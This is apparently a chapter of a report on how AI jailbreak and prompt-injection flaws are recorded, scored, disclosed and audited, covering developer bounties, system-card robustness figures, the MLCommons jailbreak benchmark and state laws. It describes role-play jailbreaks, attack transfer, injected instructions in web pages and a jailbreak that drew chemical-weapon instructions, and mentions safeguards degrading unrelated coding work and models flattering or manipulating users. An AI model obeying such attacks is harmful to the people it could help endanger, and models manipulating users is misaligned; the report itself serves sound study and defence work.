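Automated attackers are easier to keep the same. FAR.AI, for example, could run the software behind its AI Security Leaderboard on newer versions of the same models. But saved software falls behind real attackers. Franco replaced the attacking model for Fable 5.1 because the first one was no longer the strongest available. Testers who replace an attacker can run both the old and the new one on at least one model and use the difference in their results to link the two rounds.

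## Recording flaws and telling every affected developer

Testers who save their attacks can check whether the next release still has the same flaws. Other companies may need to know about those attacks, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

### Why a flaw in one model matters to others

An attack transfers if it works on systems other than the one it was designed for. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), researcher Ruth Appel explains that systems with similar training data or architectures can share flaws. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that worked on small open-weight models and then on frontier systems. Attackers can therefore practise on their own computers, where no developer can see their failed attempts or close their accounts.

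Many attacks that work on one model fail on others. In Gray Swan's second competition, for example, none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A useful flaw report therefore lists the systems that resisted the attack as well as those it broke.

Flaws also spread because products share models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Companies often build a model into a product without telling the public, so a tester who finds a flaw in the model can't know everyone who should hear about it.

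### How software security handles a flaw

Software security has had a system for recording flaws and alerting affected developers for decades. If someone finds a bug in version 4.2 of a web server, the bug gets an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a list of affected versions and a severity score, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The vendor releases version 4.3 with a fix, and anyone still running 4.2 knows to update. If several vendors' products have the same bug, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this kind of work since 1988, can alert them all and arrange a publication date.

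Each part of this record is harder to fill in for an AI flaw.

| Part of a software record | Difficulty with an AI flaw |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Testers can word one jailbreak in thousands of ways, and it may be unclear whether two versions exploit the same flaw |
| Affected version | A developer can change a hosted model or its filters without changing the name |
| Severity score | The danger depends on what the model can do and what attackers could already do without it |
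| Fix | New training or a filter may make the attack succeed less often without stopping it |
| Closed status | Later training may bring the flaw back |

A software bug is usually either present in a version or absent from it, but Longpre and colleagues note that machine-learning models lack such distinct states. If a jailbreak worked on 18% of attempts before an update and works on 1% afterwards, it would be misleading either to call the flaw "fixed" or to leave the record unchanged. The record needs a success rate, the number of attempts and a date.

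Organisers tried this approach at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. Participants in a red-teaming event had to submit statistically valid reports of flaws, and an independent panel settled disputes.

Outsiders may not be able to reproduce a flaw in a hosted model once the developer has changed the system. If the model's weights are open, anyone can reproduce the flaw indefinitely, but the developer can't remove it from copies people have already downloaded.

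### Severity scores for jailbreaks

The lack of an agreed severity scale became a practical problem in 2026, when the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says the reported reason was a narrow cyber jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic proposed a shared scale on June 30, when it announced the model's return.

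The draft that Anthropic then published, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of target or task does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0, whatever the other answers are. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example because the developer has no way to fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

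Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score 0, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every scanner detects the flaw.

These scores help a developer decide what to fix first, but they are a poor measure of whether models are becoming more robust. Over a year, a model's jailbreaks could become less severe only because rival tools had improved, or more severe only because someone had posted them online. None of the four questions directly covers how often the attack succeeds, so a record needs both the severity score and the success rate.

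In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

### The proposal of March 2025

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI. Longpre and co-author Appel summarise it in a blog post, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The proposal has four parts.

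The first is a standard flaw report. It identifies the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates, and adds tags to help developers set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's responses, the report should also include a measurement of how often the bad responses appear for relevant prompts. Another tester could then repeat the measurement on a later version and compare the results.

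The second part of the proposal is legal protection. Terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a broad reading could cover ordinary red-teaming. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against testers unless there is evidence that the testers broke the company's rules for research. The proposal also covers account bans, which can stop a tester's work without a lawsuit.

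Third, developers would extend their bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, beyond security bugs to safety and trustworthiness flaws. They would also let people report anonymously and track their reports. Many companies offer only an email address for reports.

The last part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and send them to every affected party, including model developers, data providers and the services that host models. Stanford HAI describes it as a public clearinghouse that would also track what developers did about each flaw.

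### What FLARE-AI has built

Some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, in July 2026. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a project on attacks against AI systems. Most recorded only the model's name or left further details to free text, although developers said they also needed the version and how the reporter had accessed the model.

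FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30. The reporter states whether harm has already occurred and whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose, and the tool then shows only the relevant questions. It produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and can convert it for CERT, CVE or the AI Vulnerability Database. The reporter chooses who should receive the file.

The routing of reports was mostly unfinished at launch. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) calls the tool a demo and says it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Longpre and colleagues leave the tool's effect on reporting rates to future research, so there is no evidence yet that it gets more flaws reported or fixed.

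FLARE-AI also does not store reports centrally. This protects reporters and avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal, but it means nobody can use the tool to look up a flaw's history.

The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper shows that a completed form can leave out details needed to compare models. It describes a method for extracting part of a model's weights. The system field lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo, with no dated snapshot, even though the description reports full extraction from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The report lists the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", but a tester would need a number to tell whether a later model was more resistant.

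### Existing registers

Several public registers already record AI flaws or the harm they cause, but each covers something different.

| Register | What it records | Fields on its form |
|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Failures and vulnerabilities submitted by users, grouped under security, ethics and performance | 13–19 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics against machine-learning systems, and incidents involving them | 53 |
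| AI Incident Database | Harmful events, mainly from news reports | 19 |
| CVE | Security vulnerabilities in software of all kinds | Not in the survey |

AVID comes closest to a register of model flaws, since its entries can list the affected models and the flaw's severity. An ATLAS tactic is a general method, so it remains in the catalogue when one developer blocks it. The AI Incident Database records events, such as a chatbot giving someone dangerous advice. A lack of similar entries the following year doesn't show that the developer fixed the chatbot, because people may have stopped using it or newspapers may have stopped reporting such cases.

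The CVE system suits AI flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs, such as a prompt injection that leaks private data. It is less suited to a jailbreak that produces forbidden text without breaking into anything. Longpre and colleagues say the CVE system contains only two entries related to machine learning, but their sources date from 2020 and 2023, so the true number may well be higher.

To follow a flaw across versions, a register would need to record the exact model snapshot and success rate for each test, and add new results to the same entry. Forms that collect only a model's name do not provide enough information for this. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker instead has one report for each model release. Its reports can show that a new model resists chemical misuse better than an old one, but not whether a particular jailbreak still works.

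### Where testers can report jailbreaks

Even a complete report is of little use if the developer won't accept it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete process for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but testers had to be admitted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies graded the submissions themselves, using criteria that testers couldn't see.

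Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI directed people to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed that address to report a universal jailbreak, included evidence that a model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave both want to make it easier for outsiders to report jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and publishes the AI Security Leaderboard. They are therefore not neutral, but the programmes' published rules support much of their account.

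Developers have a good reason for some secrecy, since a jailbreak that becomes public before a fix could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that confidentiality agreements last too long. Anthropic's weapons bounty, for example, forbids participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without consent. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a tester may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep prompts and harmful responses secret, but let testers warn governments and other developers, and describe their findings after a fix or a set period.

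Under its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the evaluator Transluce will generally publish security vulnerabilities in available systems within 60 days of telling the developer, unless both agree to wait while the developer works on a fix. It may also warn other developers if it thinks the flaw transfers to their systems. Transluce handles behavioural flaws, such as flattery or manipulation, case by case, partly because some are unsolved scientific problems with no specific fix to wait for.

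Google excludes jailbreaks for a different reason. It says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, since blocking one class does not make a model generally robust. Even if a full solution takes years, a developer can use a report to limit the damage. Google lets people flag bad responses within its products, but the form has no place to explain how a jailbreak works.

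Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that developers fear lawsuits, because a record of a known flaw could help someone prove negligence. This gives companies a motive to ignore reports but does not prove that any company has done so.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. However, the programme doesn't pay testers and covers only one kind of harm. Any such programme must also decide how long a tester should wait before publishing a flaw that affects every customer of an API, a question raised in *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy.

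Developers can also tell each other about flaws. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement among its members to do this, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

### Contract terms that may deter testing

Some testers never reach the reporting stage because a company's terms may forbid the test. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions at six of the nine developers in their August 2026 scorecard. Only Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict building competing products with their services, which could plausibly cover some benchmarking.

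These restrictions probably affect developers who test a competitor's model more than university researchers who publish jailbreak rates, because the developers are more likely to be building a rival model. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that companies enforce such clauses against rivals, but it is weak evidence that they would enforce them against academics.

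Uncertainty can still discourage testing. More directly, trying to obtain harmful responses usually violates a developer's usage policy. If developers tolerate only the testers they know, published comparisons will come disproportionately from those testers, who may not want to lose their access.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the developer and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude companies such as Gray Swan, Cisco and Scale, which have produced some of the largest comparisons.

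### A fictional flaw record

Suppose a tester finds a role-play jailbreak in an imaginary model called Larch 2. She uses one method to write 400 jailbreak prompts, each containing a different cyber request, and randomly divides them into four batches of 100. After testing the first batch, she files this report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | F-017 |
| System | Larch 2, March 3 snapshot, developer's API, standard filters on |
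| Flaw | Role-play makes the model help with cyber requests that it normally refuses |
| Policy violated | The developer's ban on help with malware |
| Success rate | 18 of 100 prompts with one attempt each; 1 of 100 without the role-play |
| Judge | Two people, who both had to count the response as harmful |
| Other systems | 9 of 100 on a second company's model; 0 of 100 on a third's |
| Severity | Medium on the date of the report |
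| Publication | After 60 days, without the prompts |

She sends the report to all three developers. The third should see it too, because a result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The developer of Larch 2 can pass the warning to companies that use the model in their products, because she has no way of identifying those companies herself.

She gives the developers the first batch of prompts but keeps the other three. Transluce's policy allows it to withhold some attacks to check whether a fix also works on examples the developer hasn't seen. A developer can save any prompt sent to its API, so she uses a new batch for each re-test.

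| Day | System | First batch | New batch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Larch 2 | 18 of 100 | – | Reported |
| 30 | Larch 2 with a new filter | 0 of 100 | 15 of 100 | Open |
| 55 | Larch 2 with a revised filter | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 | Reduced |
| 200 | Larch 3 | 2 of 100 | 12 of 100 | Reopened |

The first filter blocks the prompts the developer has seen but does little against new ones. If the tester had disclosed all 400 prompts, the flaw would have looked fixed on day 30. The revised filter works much better, but the tester marks the flaw as "reduced" because one attack still succeeds.

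On day 200 the tester tries the last batch on Larch 3, and 12 attacks succeed. If Larch 3 were as resistant as Larch 2 with the revised filter, a difference at least this large would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The flaw has probably returned, though the tester can't tell whether the new model is easier to jailbreak or the developer has changed the filter. She adds the result to F-017 instead of opening a new record, and warns the second company to retest its latest model.

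## What test reports disclose and withhold

A flaw record like F-017 covers a single weakness. Anyone who wants a wider view of a model's safeguards usually has to rely on its system card. Developers choose which tests to include and how much to explain about them, so the robustness figures in two cards may measure different things.

### System cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a fixed jailbreak test and an adaptive one. For the fixed test, OpenAI assembled difficult attacks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, and reported the share that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Other AI models wrote the attacks after being instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. One was GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its models before wide release (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

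OpenAI points out that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were bound to refuse fewer of these attacks, because the attackers had been trying to beat earlier models. The improvement from Sol to Astra therefore probably looks larger than it would with attacks designed for Astra. As a useful precaution, OpenAI got half of the attacks from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. Separate results for the two halves would be more informative than a total. A 90% refusal rate could mean 90% on both, or 95% on familiar kinds of attack and 85% on unfamiliar ones.

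In the adaptive test, the attackers held conversations with the model and changed strategy in response to its answers. OpenAI published a curve showing, for different values of n, how often each model avoided giving unsafe help in all n attempts. Subtracting these figures from 100% gives the attack success rate for each n. This is a clear improvement on the single scores in OpenAI's earlier cards. The judge assessed whether a response could meaningfully help with a harmful request, but the card's account of the jailbreak tests does not give the judge's error rates.

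OpenAI ran both tests without the filters it uses in production, so the results show how well it trained Astra to refuse but not how much harmful help an ordinary user could get from ChatGPT.

When OpenAI compares Astra with a predecessor, it may use a later version of the predecessor than the one it tested at launch. It also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new scores, because its policies, judges and datasets change.

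Even a single card can change after publication. OpenAI updated the Astra card on three dates in September. On September 22, it corrected the results of a health benchmark that it had set up wrongly. It also noted that it had updated some alignment evaluations, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. OpenAI lists these changes at the top of the card, which is good practice, but anyone who quotes a figure should record the date.

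Anthropic's cards give more detail about prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, the 212-page card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, separates results by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without the safeguards, and the rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. With the safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. A single "prompt injection rate" for Opus 4.6 would depend almost entirely on how much weight each type of task received.

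The two 200-attempt figures are exactly what 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios would give. Anthropic's earlier computer-use test of Opus 4.5 also appears to have had 14 scenarios. If this test had 14, attacks succeeded in three fewer scenarios with the safeguards. Even if no other scenario changed, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.25, which is weak evidence that the safeguards helped. A reader who sees only the percentages could mistake the 21-point difference for a firm result.

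Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with more safeguards on Fable. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic's benchmark table gives results for both. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Since the weights are identical, the comparison shows how much the safeguards lowered Fable's score. Publishing attack success rates for both configurations would likewise show how much the safeguards reduce successful attacks.

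paddo reports that every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own attack evaluations ran on the fallback model, which takes over when a safeguard is triggered. The success rate measured for Fable 5.1 thus depended on a different model, and Anthropic could change it by choosing another fallback, without changing Fable 5.1's weights.

This casts doubt on an inference in Anthropic's earlier card for Fable 5, which summarises how well Mythos 5 resisted attacks on agents and applies the findings "by extension" to Fable 5. Fable 5 passed some queries to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so it was not simply Mythos 5 with extra protection. Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, so an attack it would have resisted could succeed against Fable 5 if a safeguard passed the attack to Opus 4.8.

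Google's card for Gemini 3 gives no absolute success rates, which leaves much less to compare. That card covers an older model and is not a reliable guide to what Google discloses about Gemini 4. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published newer cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews an Anthropic card from the same month that again has a section on prompt injection.

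### Which figures could be set side by side

The table compares OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Fixed and adaptive jailbreaks; prompt injections by GPT-Red and Gray Swan | Prompt injections in coding, browser and computer-use tests, and by Gray Swan |
| Attempts | A range of budgets for adaptive jailbreaks | Up to 200 for Opus 4.6; 15 in Gray Swan's test of Opus 5 |
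| Safeguards | Off in the jailbreak tests | Results with and without them for computer use |
| Information on uncertainty | 95% intervals for fixed jailbreaks | The number of browser scenarios for Opus 5 (129) |
| Earlier models | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8, for Opus 5 |

Prompt injection seems to be the closest match. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%, so 0.21% succeeded. For Anthropic's Opus 5, The Decoder gives Gray Swan's success rate as 2.0% after 15 attempts, which makes OpenAI's result look about ten times better.

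But OpenAI averaged its rate over individual queries, whereas an attacker had 15 attempts against Opus 5. If attempts are independent, a rate of 0.21% per attempt becomes between 0.21% and 3.1% after 15 attempts, depending on how unevenly the successes are spread across goals. Opus 5's 2.0% falls within that range, so the apparent tenfold lead may not exist.

The attacks also differed. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker using the GPT-Red approach, then tested it with GPT-Red's evaluations. Astra's high score is good evidence that the training worked against that kind of attacker, but weaker evidence that it would work against an unfamiliar one. Other companies can't run the same test on their own models unless OpenAI shares it.

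These Anthropic figures include nothing comparable to OpenAI's jailbreak results. OpenAI's curve for adaptive jailbreaks has the same form as Anthropic's results for repeated prompt injections, but the threats are different, since a jailbreak comes from a user who asks for help with a weapon, for example, and a prompt injection comes from a stranger who hides instructions in a web page. Even if Anthropic ran OpenAI's fixed jailbreaks on Claude, the comparison would be unfair to OpenAI's earlier models, because the attackers had practised on those models.

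Gray Swan's tests offer the best chance of a real comparison, since both companies commission them rather than run them. The two results would need to come from the same edition of the test, with the same number of attempts and the same treatment of safeguards. Gray Swan is better placed to confirm this than a reader who has only the two system cards.

Such comparisons may not remain possible for long. OpenAI has dropped two prompt-injection tests that appeared in its earlier cards, including the one for connectors, because recent models score close to the maximum. That is a sensible reason to stop using a test to compare new models, but dropping the test also ends the series of results, so GPT-5.5's connectors score has no matching figure for Astra.

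### Reporting templates and how well developers follow them

A shared template could at least make it obvious when two results are not comparable. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) presents one, along with a tool that fills it in automatically from public sources. The template is based on 730 recommendations extracted from 52 papers about evaluation practice, and on interviews with 12 people in technical and policy roles.

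The framework covers the design of a test, preparations such as checking whether models have already seen the questions, the test run, later access and maintenance, and publication. Evaluators don't have to complete every field. Reuel and colleagues worry that long compulsory forms would repeat work already done for system cards, and note that developers have rarely adopted such forms.

The template also replaces a simple benchmark name with a five-level path: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to the accuracy Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced part of a test called MATH-500. A red-teaming result could have a similar path, from a family of jailbreak tests to one edition, its cyber requests, and the share of goals achieved within 100 attempts. Someone comparing two such paths would immediately see if the metrics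 differed.

Reuel and colleagues applied their template to about 102,000 published AI evaluation results, which cover 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and are not limited to red-teaming.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack at least one basic setting needed for reproduction | 96.5% |
| Typical (median) completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
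| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Metrics reported by several organisations whose scores diverged by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

Developers did worse than third parties on reproducibility. Where both had reported a result, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' records contained 16.6% of them.

These figures may understate what developers publish. The tool relies on databases and a language model that extracts information from documents, so a field can be empty because the tool missed published information. The 51.9% comes from the small minority of results that more than one organisation has reported, which may not be typical. Still, even a large error in the 96.5% would leave most results without enough information for someone else to repeat the test.

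Reporting all the basic settings would not be enough for red-teaming. The reproducibility check mainly uses temperature, another randomness setting, maximum response length, prompt template and reasoning setting. A jailbreak result could include all of these and still omit the attempt budget and the active filters.

The tool also treats "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as variant names that need matching to a stable identifier, which keeps one model from appearing in the database as several. But "gpt-4" is an alias and "gpt-4-0613" is a snapshot, so assigning both to one model could combine results from two different versions.

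STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is narrower in purpose, written for tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. Reuel and colleagues classify it as covering part of a reporting framework, without a format for data from individual test runs or a tool for monitoring compliance. A developer could follow it carefully when reporting what a model can do and still say little about how hard the model's safeguards are to break.

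The Canadian AI Safety Institute has published more general guidance through ISED, Canada's industry department. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out a minimum for every evaluation report:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- the method, including how the evaluator scored responses
- the model or system tested, with its version and settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
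- any conflicts of interest, such as a relationship with the developer

The guidance recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For example, if a model succeeds on 83 of 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar questions is 74% to 89%. Another model that succeeds on 87 may not be better, since the two intervals would overlap.

This is a useful warning, but when both models answered the same questions, their intervals can overlap even though the difference is real. In the earlier example with 264 requests, the intervals are about 7% to 14% for the old version and 4% to 10% for the new one, yet comparing the results request by request gave good evidence of an improvement. Readers can't make this comparison from a report that gives only rates and intervals. They need to know which requests succeeded on each version, even if the evaluator identifies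 the requests only by number.

### What MLCommons publishes and what it keeps back

Numerical results would not reveal how an attack works, but many of the other details that make a test reproducible would also help attackers. The Canadian guidance suggests sharing different amounts with different audiences. The public would get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments could see more sensitive material under controls, and developers might get full details of the flaws in their own systems. For jailbreaks, ISED recommends withholding from the public anything that could help someone misuse a model, and describing the data and set-up only in general terms.

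MLCommons follows a similar approach in version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark.

| Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|
| Each system's overall grades and resilience gap | Each system's results by hazard and by type of attack |
| Results by hazard and by type of attack, averaged over all systems | The specific attacks, attack prompts and code |
| The judge's rubric, stages and error rates | The models that make up the judge, their instructions and decision thresholds |

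Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible. For each hazard, they considered the worst realistic harm rather than the harm they expected. They asked how severe, widespread and reversible that harm would be, whether the content had a lawful purpose, and whether attackers were held back more by a lack of information or a lack of materials.

These questions led MLCommons to different plans for the two most sensitive hazards. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results averaged over all systems, because such weapons could cause catastrophic harm and a lack of specialised knowledge is one of the main obstacles for an attacker. It expects to publish results for each system in future on material that sexually exploits children, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

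MLCommons will publish a system's results for a particular hazard only with margins of error, because results this sensitive "carry an obligation of accuracy". One of its member organisations suggested this condition. Version 1.0 can't meet it, so MLCommons withheld these results for all 11 hazards.

With only 24 plain requests per hazard, one flagged response gives a system a rate of 4.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 20%. Turning the same 24 requests into many different attacks produces more responses, but these add less information than responses to the same number of new requests would. Any such interval would also cover only sampling error and not the judge's mistakes, because the judge returns a verdict without a level of confidence.

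The condition protects developers from false accusations on serious subjects, but MLCommons applies it unevenly. It published the overall grades, which come from the same unreliable judge. Those grades are based on 264 plain requests instead of 24, which reduces the sampling error but not the judge's bias. It is also less clear why results on defamation or intellectual property need as much protection as results on weapons.

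Withholding the details makes the benchmark less useful to buyers. Under attack, the average unsafe-response rate for violent crimes was 16.67%. All eight systems could have had that rate, or two could have had a rate of 67% and the other six a rate of zero. A company that cares about this hazard would want to avoid those two, but it cannot identify them from the published average. It also cannot recalculate the overall score using its own weights.

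Averages by type of attack are similarly limited. Role-play and template attacks led to unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for encoding tricks and several other types. A developer can learn from these averages which types of attack deserve attention, but not whether its own model is vulnerable to them.

In its Canadian guidance, ISED asks evaluators to identify the model they used as a judge, including its version and prompt. MLCommons (Maple and colleagues) withholds these details to stop developers from tuning their models to the judge. Withholding them prevents outsiders from testing whether the judge treats one system's style of answer unfairly, but if they are public, a later improvement in scores may come partly from such tuning.

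The strongest objection to MLCommons's approach is that outsiders cannot check what it withholds. MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses, human labels and scores private, but says authorised auditors and researchers can examine them under controlled conditions. The reviews so far include a member organisation's review of the attack code. The benchmark's contributors include people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and Google made two of the eight systems. This doesn't suggest that anyone manipulated the results, but a review by someone with no connection to MLCommons would be more convincing.

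Partial disclosure can still expose mistakes. Readers can calculate the impossible harmful-response rate of −42% only because MLCommons published its judge's error rates. Outsiders cannot similarly check how faithfully MLCommons reproduced each attack.

MLCommons could guard against undetected changes to its prompts without publishing them by releasing a hash of the complete set before testing. An authorised reviewer could later recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had replaced inconvenient prompts. A matching hash wouldn't show that the original set was fair.

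### What the law makes developers publish

Companies that develop frontier models can't keep everything private. Four sets of rules now require disclosure, outside scrutiny or both.

The EU's Code of Practice offers providers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the results are correct for the conditions tested), external validity (the results carry over to relevant conditions outside the test) and reproducibility (repeating the test gives the same results). Providers report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

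California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They may redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

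New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

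Suppose one company gives attackers one attempt per goal with its filters on and reports a 2% success rate. Another allows 100 attempts per goal with its filters off and reports 40%. Both could publish accurate summaries under the state laws. Both tests could be valid and reproducible in the sense of the EU Code, since each could correctly measure what it was designed to measure. An auditor in Illinois could confirm that both companies had run their tests as described, but the results would still not show which company's model is safer.

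None of the four sets of rules prescribes a common list of goals, attempt budget or judge. The EU Code comes closest to requiring a comparison, through its exemption for "similarly safe" models, but doesn't specify how to make one.

If a law specified a particular test, developers would train for it, and the test could be out of date before legislators amended the law. A law could instead require companies to report certain facts about whatever test they use, including the attempt budget, the active safeguards and the judge's error rates. Readers could then see immediately that the 2% and the 40% aren't comparable.

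### How much an audit can confirm

Legal duties to publish have limited value if nobody checks what companies publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that openness alone can't solve this, because some information is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors get secure access to private information, verify the company's safety claims, and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors already do for company accounts.

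Audits vary in how much they can confirm, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the organisation more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions.

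To check a red-team result, an auditor who relies heavily on the company could read its test report and repeat some attacks on a version the company provides. An auditor with deeper access could also search the logs for unreported tests and check that customers received the version that was tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine developers lets outsiders do this last check.

Because AI systems change quickly, an audit conclusion may become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions no longer apply. A new model release or a serious incident would prompt another review, and automated monitoring would look for smaller changes. An attack success rate would then have an expiry condition, such as a change to the filters.

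Auditors need independence as well as access, because companies that choose and pay their auditors can look for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditing and the AI industry, and having a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became standard. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, although financial auditing has many of the same arrangements.

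An assurance level describes how far to trust a company's claims, not how safe its models are. If one model has a 30% attack success rate confirmed at AAL-2 and another has a 5% rate confirmed at AAL-1, readers can be more confident in the 30% figure, but the higher level doesn't make the first model safer. Two results confirmed at the same level may also come from tests with different attacks and attempt budgets. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics instead of only checking the ones a company has chosen. An auditor could then run the same well-designed test at two companies, but readers could compare the results only if both companies agreed to let the auditor publish them together.

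## Joint tests and agreement on method

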